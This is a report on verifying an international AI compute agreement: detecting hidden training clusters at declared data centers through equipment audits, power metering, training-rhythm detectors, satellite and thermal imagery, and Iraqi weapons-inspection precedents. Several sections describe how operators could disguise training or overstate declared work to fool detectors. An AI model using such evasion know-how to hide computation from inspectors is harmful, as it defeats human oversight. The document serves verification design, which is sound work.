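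### How many alarms would be false

Because ordinary sites often have spare capacity, even a fairly good test will mostly flag honest ones. In an example with assumed numbers, an agreement covers 500 declared sites, five of which are diverting equipment to an undeclared cluster. Inspectors flag any site whose transformer capacity exceeds its declared needs by more than a set allowance. This test flags 80% of the diverting sites, or four, and 20% of the honest ones, or 99.

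Inspectors would then flag four diverting sites (80% of 5) and 99 honest ones (20% of 495), so only about 4% of the flagged sites would be diverting. The test would still save effort, because 103 sites picked at random would include only one diverting site on average. But it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because it would flag 100 sites even if no state cheated.

A false alarm rate of 20% may also be too low. Judging by the Texas averages, a rule that flagged every site peaking below half of its grid connection could flag most honest cloud sites. At a false alarm rate of 60%, inspectors would flag 297 honest sites to find the same four violators.

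Inspectors can reduce false alarms by requiring a second mismatch before they act. Suppose they also test whether a site has too many chillers, and that 80% of diverting sites and 20% of honest ones fail, as on the transformer test. If a site's result on one test doesn't affect its chances on the other, the rates multiply, so 64% of diverting sites and 4% of honest ones fail both. Inspectors would then catch about three violators and flag about 20 honest sites.

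| Sites flagged if they fail | Diverting | Honest | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer test only | 4 | 99 | 4% |
| Both tests, independent | 3.2 | 19.8 | 14% |
| Both tests, half of the honest sites that fail one also fail the other | 3.2 | 49.5 | 6% |
| Both tests, the same honest sites fail each | 3.2 | 99 | 3% |

The last two rows are probably more accurate. An operator who expects to grow orders extra transformers and chillers, which sit idle until customers arrive. If the customers never come, that alone makes the site fail both tests. Grid records would not add much, because the operator would have based its request for a larger connection on the same plan. The chiller test still makes records harder to forge, but it doesn't help an inspector tell a violator from an operator who overestimated demand.

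The violators' results may also be linked, because a cluster at another location needs both power and cooling. A site that has diverted transformers has probably diverted chillers too. The chiller test would then catch close to four of the five violators instead of three, but inspectors would still be left with dozens of honest sites.

A more useful test would look for something that overbuilding doesn't cause. An honest operator with too many transformers still has them on site, so inspectors could count the units and compare their serial numbers with the delivery records. Suppose this count finds units missing at 80% of the diverting sites and at 5% of the honest sites that failed the transformer test. Inspectors would be left with about three diverting sites and five honest ones. The five honest operators might have sold the missing units, returned them to the supplier or moved them to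 another of their sites. Inspectors could check each explanation by asking where the units are and reading the serial numbers there.

Counting units would not expose a cluster on the declared site, because no units have left it. The second mismatch to look for there is a power draw higher than the declared work needs. Honest overbuilding produces too much equipment and too little load, so failed expansion plans can hardly explain a site with both surplus equipment and excess load.

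## What metered load can reveal about undeclared work

Inspectors can use equipment ratings to work out what a site could run, and meter readings to work out what it did run. A meter-based test for undeclared work is only as reliable as the estimate of how much power the declared work should have used.

### The unexplained load

Inspectors subtract the power they expect from the power they measure:

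Unexplained load = metered power − PUE × power of the declared work

Suppose an operator's declared work should require 30 MW of IT load at a site with a PUE of 1.3. The whole site should then draw 39 MW. If the meter at the grid connection averages 45 MW, 6 MW is unexplained.

Part of that gap may come from errors in the estimate. Even the statistical model by Newkirk and colleagues was off by about 11%, so 10% is a reasonable allowance for the IT power. That is 3 MW, or 3.9 MW after multiplying by the PUE. An uncertainty of 0.05 in the PUE adds 1.5 MW (0.05 × 30). If the two errors are independent, they combine like this:

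Uncertainty = √(3.9² + 1.5²) ≈ 4.2 MW

Inspectors would therefore struggle to tell a hidden cluster of about 4 MW from a mistake in their own estimate. At Meta's figure of 1.39 kW per chip, 4.2 MW would power 3,000 H100s, or about 2,300 if it also had to power their cooling. At 35% utilization, either cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP within about two weeks but would need three or four years to reach 10^26.

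If 10% and 0.05 are typical errors rather than the largest possible ones, about one honest site in six would exceed a 4.2 MW allowance by chance. Across 500 sites, that is about 80 false alarms. Doubling the allowance to 8.4 MW would cut them to about 11, but it would also double the size of the cluster that could go unnoticed.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the IT power. If inspectors knew the PUE exactly, the total uncertainty would fall only from 4.2 to 3.9 MW, whereas halving the error in the IT power would reduce it to 2.5 MW.

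### Errors that longer measurement can reduce

Random noise in a meter's readings averages out over time. If each reading is off by about 1 MW in either direction, the average of 100 independent readings is off by about 0.1 MW. Averaging does not reduce a calibration error, so a meter that reads 1% high will overstate a constant 39 MW load by about 0.4 MW however many readings are taken.

The error in predicting IT power is mostly of the fixed kind. A 30 MW load is about 2,700 servers with eight H100s each. If each server missed its prediction by 10% independently, the errors would largely cancel, and the total would be off by only 0.2%. But the servers probably run similar work on the same software, so a prediction that is too low for one is too low for most.

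Kimpson and colleagues' measurements on an A100 help explain why predictions go wrong. The chip's energy use per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, mainly with the number format, since less precise numbers take less energy to multiply. Even within one common format, it varied twofold, almost entirely because some values take more energy to multiply than others. Inspectors who know only the total energy can't tell a few operations that each use a lot of energy from many that each use little, however long they watch.

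Kimpson and colleagues turned these ranges into a limit on how much work an operator could hide on a declared chip:

Hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in idle energy) / lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, with the chip 42% busy on declared work, the limit on hidden work is 1.16 times the operations that the chip could perform in the declared format (it can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a faster format). The researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the operations possible in the declared format. The limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors can re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions and several other restrictions apply to the operator. The experiment used the chip's own energy counter, so it does not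 include the errors of an outside meter. A separate undeclared cluster would also escape the limit on free time, because it has its own chips.

The PUE is easier to determine. It changes with the weather, but inspectors would learn the pattern from a year of readings. They also have to agree with the operator on what counts as IT load. Newkirk and colleagues point out that the fans inside a server draw power through the server's own supply, so a meter counts them as IT load even though they do cooling. At the Meta site, the cooling racks beside the chip racks use about 3% as much power as the servers. Moving that 3% from IT load to cooling would raise a PUE of 1.3 to 1.34, an increase that takes up most of the 0.05 allowance.

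Inspectors can work around a fixed error by watching for changes in the unexplained load. If it stays at 2 MW for months and then rises to 6 MW while the declared work stays the same, the fixed error can't explain the increase. But a hidden cluster that was already running when inspectors installed the meter would not cause such an increase, so they should start metering before the operator installs any chips.

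### Where to put the meters

| Position | What inspectors can measure | What they would miss | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Power the whole site imports | On-site generation | Utility records |
| Main switchboard | Each branch, often with its cooling | Circuits that bypass the board | Electrical rooms |
| Rack panel | A group of racks | Racks on unknown circuits | Data halls |
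| Rack power supply | One rack | Undeclared racks | The operator's records |
| Chip power cable | One chip | Every chip without a probe | Inside of the servers |

Inspectors who can enter the data halls can avoid most of the prediction error by measuring the declared racks' power directly. If their panel meters are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty in the example falls from 4.2 MW to about 1.5 MW, nearly all of it from the PUE. Metering the chillers and pumps would reduce the remaining uncertainty, since inspectors could measure the cooling load instead of estimating it.

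Inspectors can also compare the power entering each switchboard with the total leaving it on circuits they know. With meters accurate to 1%, the comparison could be off by a few tens of kilowatts on a 3 MW board, plus small cable losses. A site with 30 MW of IT load might have 12 such boards. If a hidden 4.2 MW load were spread evenly over them, each would show a gap of 350 kW, and inspectors could trace the cables from any board with a gap.

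Readings from racks' own power supplies are the easiest to collect because operators already record them, but they are a poor basis for this calculation. Ardestani and colleagues think the overstatement at Meta's site comes from how the devices average their readings and from manufacturers designing them to err on the high side. An overstated IT load makes the declared work appear to explain more power than it does. If the readings were 5% too high, the declared 30 MW would appear as 31.5 MW, and the calculation would miss almost 2 MW of hidden load.

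Meta's engineers corrected the bias by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings. This matched the panel sensors most closely, but inspectors can't assume the same correction works for other hardware. The operator also controls the power supplies and their software, so inspectors need their own panel meters to check them.

### The rhythm of a training run

Inspectors can look at how a site's power use changes from second to second, as well as how much power it uses. The chips in a large training run work in step, so their combined power drops by about 30% each time they exchange results, about once a second, a pattern that inference doesn't produce. If 3,000 hidden H100s drew 4 MW while training, their load could rise and fall by about 1 MW every second or so.

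*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for a meter that measures a whole facility. The rhythm of a training run's power draw drifts as some chips slow down or hardware overheats, so a test for one fixed frequency soon fails. In their simulations, the better of two such tests caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% once the rhythm drifted slightly. Their detector splits a recording into 16-second pieces, finds the strongest frequencies in each, and looks for a path that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. It caught at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings.

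To use this method, inspectors need a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to about a third. Meta's existing records would be too coarse. Its rack power supplies average each reading over a second, Meta logs those readings only every few seconds, and its system for collecting readings from electrical equipment polls each device every three seconds at best.

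Kimpson and colleagues also simulated an operator who knows how the detector works and tries to disguise the training in eight ways. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. The strongest version hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a test that combined a full day of recordings still caught 87% of runs, with false alarms at about 0.1% of honest sites. Disguising the run also made training less efficient, requiring 93% more computing to reach the same result in a small experiment on one chip.

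These results come from simulated power data. The simulated training load follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference load themselves and have not checked it against real sites. In most of the simulations, the training run used 90% of the AI work's power. The detector still worked when they reduced that share to 20%, but a hidden 4 MW cluster would make up only about 10% of the load in the example. Inspectors therefore can't yet assume that the detector would find the clusters that the power calculation misses.

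The detector would be most useful at sites that declare inference or ordinary cloud work, since declared training also produces a rhythmic load. Even at an inference site, other repetitive work can set it off, such as scientific programs that run in a loop or large batches of queries processed together. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of known false signals for each site, but warn that an operator who knew the list could time its training to match one of them.

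### Experiments on individual chips

Researchers have also tried to identify workloads from measurements of single chips, and have tested their methods against operators who try to hide training. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Their classifier ignored the current's overall size and relied mostly on how it fluctuated. Training stood out mainly because of the step in each cycle when the chip updates the model. Memory speed limits that step, so the current fluctuates less than during the rest of the cycle.

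Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used the chips' built-in sensors, which need no extra hardware and slow the work very little. But the operator's software reads the sensors, so an operator could report invented readings or replay old ones.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of an H200 doing permitted work and had a detector flag anything that differed from it, instead of teaching a classifier what training looks like. The detector raised the alarm a median of three seconds after hidden training began, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

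| Study | Measurement | Sample | Overall result | Operator hiding the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in chip sensors | 9 types of chip | 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 1,610 recordings of 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | 48 to 88% in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one H200 | 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of training detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
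| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | 200 five-minute recordings of each kind | At least 96% of training detected | 87% detected within a day in the hardest case |

The experiments with current probes are the most encouraging, but each used a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp added their extra rule after seeing which disguise worked best, so it may do less well against a new one. Disguising the training also slowed it by 28 to 69%. Kimpson used a small model of 168 million parameters and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the detector. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that identifying work from power readings would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, and easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The newer results make their judgment about the difficulty look somewhat pessimistic for single chips, though no state has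 tried to defeat these detectors.

Inspectors can put probes only on chips they know about, so these methods would not reveal an undeclared cluster. They could expose undeclared training on declared chips, which power totals alone can't do. They would also show whether the declared work is really running, which inspectors need to know before they subtract its power from the metered load.

Operators would have good reason to object to the probes. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used similar physical signals to work out the structure and weights of AI models, and have used patterns inside some models to reconstruct users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that probes would need tamper protection and probably continuous on-site monitoring. A switchboard meter is much less intrusive because it measures the combined load of thousands of chips.

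Network traffic could also provide evidence. Kimpson and colleagues mention network taps but prefer power meters, which they think require less trust in the operator's hardware.

### Power smoothing

An honest operator may remove the rhythm for reasons unrelated to inspections. When tens of thousands of chips change their power draw together, the swings can destabilize the electricity grid and damage the site's equipment. Meta therefore wrote software that runs meaningless calculations on each chip only when training leaves it idle. These calculations can draw almost 800 W on a GB200. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software completely removed the training pulses from a very large cluster's power use and slowed training by less than 3%.

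If smoothing becomes routine, inspectors won't be able to treat a flat load as suspicious or as a sign that a site isn't training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated an operator who raised the power of the quiet phase toward that of the busy phase, and their detector still caught every run. But they did not test the detector on Meta's software, which may leave a much fainter trace.

Smoothing also makes the unexplained load harder to calculate. A chip doing filler work draws power without doing declared work, so an estimate of load based on declared computation will be too low. Suppose smoothing raises the average IT load of the example site from 30 to 31.5 MW. An honest operator would then have about 2 MW of unexplained load, and a violator could blame smoothing for a similar gap. Inspectors who measure the racks directly avoid this problem because their measurements include the filler's power.

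How inspectors can respond to a flat load depends on the type of smoothing. Some operators may use batteries that charge during the quiet phase and discharge during the busy one. A meter between the batteries and the chips would then record the original rhythm, as would a meter on the batteries. If the batteries are inside the racks, inspectors would need access to the racks. Software like Meta's is harder to deal with, because the chip itself draws steady power and a meter anywhere upstream would record a flat load. Inspectors could ask the operator to turn the software off for a few minutes in one hall at a time. Meta controls its software with a single setting, so this should be technically simple, but the operator and the grid company would have to agree that the power swings from one hall were safe.

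### Overstated declarations

The formula subtracts whatever the operator declares, so an operator can hide a load by overstating the legitimate work. If the declared work should use 30 MW but the chips doing it actually draw 25 MW, a hidden cluster with an IT load of 5 MW (about 3,600 H100s) would leave no unexplained load. In their A100 study, Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on hidden work assumes the declared work really ran, and that a power meter can't confirm this.

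The simplest remedy is to put panel meters on the declared racks, so that inspectors can subtract the measured load from the total instead of relying on the operator's estimate. Installing the meters requires access to the data halls but not to the operator's code or data. The meters would show how much power the declared chips used but not whether they did the declared work, so inspectors would still need compute accounting to rule out prohibited training on them.

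Inspectors could check the work itself by re-running samples of it, but they would need the code, the data and the model, as well as a trusted data center, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for such access, but Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that an operator can pass one type of proof with little computation, using a model that does little real work.

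Kimpson's method of recording permitted work in advance needs only temporary access to the hardware, but it has a similar weakness. If inspectors leave out a type of permitted work, the detector will usually raise constant false alarms, and they will notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recordings, the detector may classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test a detector by running training that they control and checking for an alarm, but in some of Kimpson's experiments, a corrupted detector passed this test and still missed training that ran alongside other work. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips run during the recordings.

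### Power generated on site

A hidden cluster that runs on the site's own generators, gas turbines or solar panels would not appear on the utility's meter. Inspectors therefore need to measure the total supply:

Total supply = grid imports − grid exports + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

Over a month, batteries supply almost no net energy, because they have to take in at least as much as they give out. They can disguise how a load varies over time but can't supply it for long. Generators can supply power for as long as they have fuel.

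The operator would probably control any meters already fitted to the generators, so inspectors should also check fuel deliveries. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity. A 4.2 MW load uses about 100 MWh a day, which takes about 25,000 liters of diesel, close to a full tanker truck. If a truck arrives every day and there have been no power outages, the operator would need to explain where the fuel is going.

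Delivery records alone are not enough, because honest operators keep fuel for emergencies. If the example site stored enough fuel to carry its full 39 MW load for two days, that fuel would carry a 4.2 MW load for more than 18 days. Inspectors should therefore also read the tank levels and the generators' running hours, and compare them with the dates of outages and routine tests. For gas turbines, they would need a meter on the pipeline. The utility can't supply any of these readings unless it also sells the gas, so inspectors would need access to the generator yard, the fuel tanks and the operator's fuel invoices.

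## What satellite and thermal images show about a site's size

Much of a data center's power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, so inspectors can count it from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After local residents complained, xAI began dismantling the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

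Inspectors already know where a declared site is, so images are mainly useful for estimating its size. They can compare that estimate with the power the declared chips need, without relying on the operator's records.

### From fans to megawatts

Analysts can look at a data center's outdoor cooling units, backup generators and substation to estimate how much power it can use. The cooling units are the most useful, because nearly all the electricity the chips draw has to leave the building as heat.

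Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Analysts then count the units and calculate:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the ratio of a site's total power capacity to its IT capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. Analysts need images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less to count the small fans on an air-cooled chiller.

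Analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, at one building on Google's Omaha site, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Backup generators are easier to measure because US operators usually need an air quality permit that states the generators' number and capacity. Operators often install enough generators to carry a site's full load, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity. Inspectors can therefore learn more from a surplus of generators than from a shortage.

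Analysts can also estimate a substation's capacity by comparing it with one whose capacity they know. At Colossus, the local utility had published that one planned substation would have a capacity of 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW, which matched the utility's plans. The utility had announced those plans five months before the image was taken, so this was not a blind test.

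### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double what Epoch AI's model predicts. The model has been more accurate at real sites. In two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it could compare the model's result only with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it adjusted the model to fit these same sites, so the error at a new site could be larger.

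The estimate for Colossus was much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' study is not an independent check of the method, because its author had also worked on Epoch AI's project.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can produce much larger errors. Epoch AI's model for cooling towers put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for its size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips, because the building has no obvious outdoor fans.

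Permits and company documents help catch mistakes in estimates made from images. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates came from its own models, so the six are not all independent.

Public records are scarcer in some countries. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power, and lists images, the cooling model and data on chips as its sources, but no permits or company documents. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site could have between 158 and 309 MW.

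Converting megawatts into computing adds another error, because analysts often have to guess which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole Google site in Omaha is about 840 per megawatt. Inspectors can avoid this conversion by comparing the visible cooling with the power that the declared chips need.

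### How large a surplus images could reveal

Epoch AI's error figure allows a rough estimate of the smallest surplus that images could reveal at a declared site, if errors are equally likely in either direction and follow a bell curve when expressed as ratios. Neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists gives a minimum.

If inspectors flagged any site whose estimated capacity was more than 1.4 times what its declaration requires, they would flag about one honest site in ten by chance. A site declared at 100 MW with 140 MW of real capacity would be flagged only half the time. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of flagging it only if its real capacity were at least about 196 MW, almost twice the declared figure.

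Estimates from images alone would miss a 40 MW surplus half the time, and that much power could run about 29,000 H100s. At 35% utilization, those chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over a day but would need about three years to reach 10^27. Like checks on deliveries, these estimates are therefore of little use for enforcing the lower caps.

Spare chillers make the comparison harder because they look the same as the others from above. The earlier example site declares 30,000 H100s, which need 42 MW, but its 84 chillers can remove 118 MW of heat if all of them run. Whether inspectors flag the site depends on how much spare cooling they accept.

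| Spare cooling that inspectors accept | Cooling at an honest site | Estimate that triggers a flag | Chance of flagging the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 MW | 59 MW | Over 99% |
| One spare for every three chillers | 56 MW | 78 MW | 94% |
| A full duplicate | 84 MW | 118 MW | About 50% |

Empty racks can add to a site's spare cooling capacity even when the operator is hiding nothing. Epoch AI cites a report that about 76% of the racks were occupied in the new development area around the Huawei site. If the cooling was built for full halls, its capacity would be about a third more than the installed chips needed.

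Inspectors who have visited a site can estimate its cooling capacity much more accurately, because they can read each chiller's capacity from its rating plate instead of estimating it with a model. After that, they only need later images to check whether the number of units has changed. An 85th chiller at the example site would add enough cooling for about 1,000 H100s, and one more tower at the Omaha building would add 30 MW. But the number would not change if a hidden cluster were cooled by chillers already counted as spares.

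### Undeclared halls and missing equipment

Images are better suited to finding an undeclared second hall. The hall would need its own outdoor cooling, unless it used spare units nearby, and would take a long time to build. At the Huawei site, buildings took about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to full operation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse for counting fans, but they show land clearing and new buildings, and they are taken often enough to catch most projects of that length.

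The Federation of American Scientists used satellite images to check the developer Khazna's account of its progress on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A mismatch like this calls for an explanation but doesn't establish an intent to deceive, since Khazna may have used "complete" loosely and companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate progress. Images taken during construction can also show the floor layout for racks, which satellites can't see once the roof is on. Inspectors should therefore keep images from the whole construction period and compare them with the declared floor plan.

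An operator might declare the second hall as storage or ordinary computing. The Huawei site has three zones, and Epoch AI counts only two as AI facilities because the third lacks the cooling that AI chips need. If the third zone gained a row of cooling towers while its declaration stayed the same, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

Software can help find data centers in satellite images, but its results are weakest for small buildings. In 2025 the AI researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings as data centers from these images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every facility in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate, since a program that caught half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and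 Barten also warn that the 10 MW figure comes from this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The program recognizes data centers but doesn't measure them, so at a declared campus it could only help pick out a building that the operator calls something else.

If an operator diverts equipment to another location, inspectors can check whether the images show less equipment than the delivery records list. If 42 of the example site's 84 chillers had gone elsewhere, the records would list 84 and the images would show 42. Inspectors would need delivery records from the suppliers, but they wouldn't have to estimate power in megawatts.

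The count works only for equipment that stands outdoors. Water-cooled chillers, batteries and most switchgear are usually indoors. Substations in China are often indoors too, as are some in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Equipment missing from the images may also be in a warehouse awaiting installation, so inspectors would have to visit and count the units before concluding that any had left.

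### Whether the cooling is running

Inspectors can't tell from an estimate of a site's capacity how much of it the operator uses. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that Harvard researchers used satellite images to list 403 large US data centers and estimated their combined consumption at 68 to 99 TWh a year. The range reflects different assumptions about how much of their capacity the sites were using.

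Ordinary images give some clues about activity. Moving fan blades leave colored smears, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapor. In March 2026, one of the Huawei buildings had cooling towers in place but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI judged that it wasn't yet running at full capacity. By May, the fans were turning and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI counted the building as operational.

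Thermal cameras record heat directly. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center unit with a reported start date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling equipment was installed but uniformly cold, and SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that the unit was not running. SynMax's satellite tracking of construction had not yet classed the unit as complete.

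Thermal images could help inspectors check an operator's claim that surplus equipment is for future expansion. If a hall is still waiting for chips, its chillers should be cold. If they are warm for weeks, something inside is producing heat. Inspectors would learn less from a hall already in use, where some heat is normal. A hidden 4 MW cluster there might need only three more chillers running, and operators may spread the load over all their chillers, which would make the spares warm too.

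Satellite images are coarser than drone images. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that the company's satellites can show when a data center starts operating and which parts of its substation are carrying load. Each pixel covers 3.5 by 3.5 meters, so one of the 5.5-meter fans at Omaha would fill about two pixels. That may be enough to show which towers are running, but not to see the small fans on a chiller.

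SatVu markets the images to investors, and its article gives no error rates and shows only one site close up, a bitcoin mine in Texas. Scher and Thiergart independently judge that infrared satellites could help detect working data centers within a year, but they did not test any. After SatVu launched its second satellite in March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists listed thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research. Until someone compares such images with metered loads, inspectors should use them to check whether a hall is running, not to estimate its power use in megawatts.

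Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone footage to decide when a site is operating. A state can refuse permission to fly drones, so an agreement would have to give inspectors the right to fly them over declared sites.

### Shared campuses and unusual cooling

Images are harder to interpret where several companies build close together. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers there. A substation next to a declared hall may supply a neighbor, and even when the boundaries between sites are clear, outsiders often don't know which company uses the chips. Inspectors could ask each operator to mark its equipment on an image of the campus, then look for equipment that nobody has marked.

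Closed-loop cooling systems recirculate water instead of evaporating it, so they don't produce the vapor that can indicate activity at a site. They still have to release the heat outdoors, usually through fans, which inspectors can count if they identify the equipment correctly.

A site that sells its waste heat, for example to warm nearby homes, pipes some of it away, so its chillers may look idle in winter while its chips are running at full power. The operator would probably still install enough cooling for the summer, when few customers want heat, so the number of chillers should remain a fair guide to capacity. Inspectors would need a meter on the pipe to find out how much heat the site is producing.

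## Cases in which a declared civilian site hid another activity

There is no publicly documented case of an operator oversizing a declared data center to host undeclared AI training. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because no inspectors are checking yet. The nearest cases come from weapons inspections in Iraq, cryptocurrency mining in China and US export controls on AI chips. Iraq admitted its hidden programs, and a Chinese court convicted an official who had protected a cryptocurrency mine. The chip case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and nobody has proved that it broke the law.

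### Iraq's nuclear site at Tuwaitha

Iraq ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear material. Most of that material was at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad with two working research reactors. Inspectors came about twice a year, compared the reactor fuel with Iraq's records and found none missing. They again found none missing in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

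Iraqi scientists had been working since the early 1980s on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same center. Their main method used large magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight, which takes a lot of electricity. They also put undeclared uranium into one of the inspected reactors, then extracted a few grams of plutonium from that uranium. Iraq was hiding work both next to the declared equipment and inside it. Similarly, a data center operator might install unreported chips or use reported ones for a prohibited training run.

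On routine visits, inspectors could check only agreed points in the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and they had no right to enter neighboring buildings. The IAEA could in principle demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used that power to search for undeclared sites.

The program became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and gave inspectors access to any site they chose. Within weeks, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the magnet program to US officials, and satellites photographed Iraqis moving large metal discs that turned out to be parts of the magnets. In June, inspectors caught up with trucks carrying the equipment away and photographed them while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July, about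 nine years after it began.

Iraq's large enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, needed a lot of power, but unusual power demand did not expose the program. David Kay, who led several of the inspections in 1991, later listed hidden power and water lines at Tarmiya among Iraq's methods of deception. Inspectors who can enter a data center shouldn't assume that its visible substation is its only source of power.

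Iraq's success in hiding its nuclear weapons work led to stronger inspection powers elsewhere. In 1992, the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand special inspections. It also told states to provide design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility, instead of 180 days before nuclear material arrives. North Korea refused the IAEA's request for a special inspection the following year, so the legal right to inspect did not guarantee access.

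The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997, goes further by requiring states that accept it to describe every building on a nuclear site, including those with no nuclear material. Inspectors already on the site can ask to enter any of these buildings at short notice, and can wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium. States must also report their exports of listed nuclear equipment and, if the IAEA asks, confirm their imports.

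An AI agreement could copy the rules on buildings and equipment almost directly. Operators would describe every building on a campus, including any they called warehouses, and report the transformers and chillers they received. The dust test has no equivalent for AI, because a training run leaves no residue. Once a violator had removed the chips, inspectors would have only the wiring, cooling pipes and any surviving meter records to examine. During a run, however, the cluster should be easier to notice than laboratory work because it constantly draws power and gives off heat.

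### Growth media and the Al Hakam plant

Iraq's biological weapons program is the closest precedent for comparing deliveries with declared needs. Biological weapons makers grow bacteria in nutrient mixtures called growth media, which hospitals also use, in small amounts, to identify infections. After the Gulf War, Iraq admitted only to a small research program. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created to dismantle Iraq's weapons, suspected that the program had been much larger.

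UNSCOM's inspectors followed leads from intelligence agencies and collected evidence of Iraq's purchases from its foreign suppliers. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 metric tons of growth media in 1988. Iraq said it had bought the media for hospital laboratories, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The imports would have lasted almost 200 years, but growth media usually spoils after about five.

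The packaging did not fit the explanation either, because hospital laboratories buy media in packs of a kilogram or less and Iraq had ordered large drums. About 17 metric tons of media were missing. Iraq claimed that it had sent them to regional hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them there after the war. In April 1995, UNSCOM told the Security Council that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the media to make weapons.

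UNSCOM also had doubts about Al Hakam, a plant in the desert southwest of Baghdad that Iraq had started building in 1988. Iraq said the plant made protein for animal feed. The fermentation tanks could have served that purpose, and inspectors who visited in 1991 could not prove that they had another use. But the buildings were far apart, some were bunkers, and the site had much tighter security than an animal feed plant needed.

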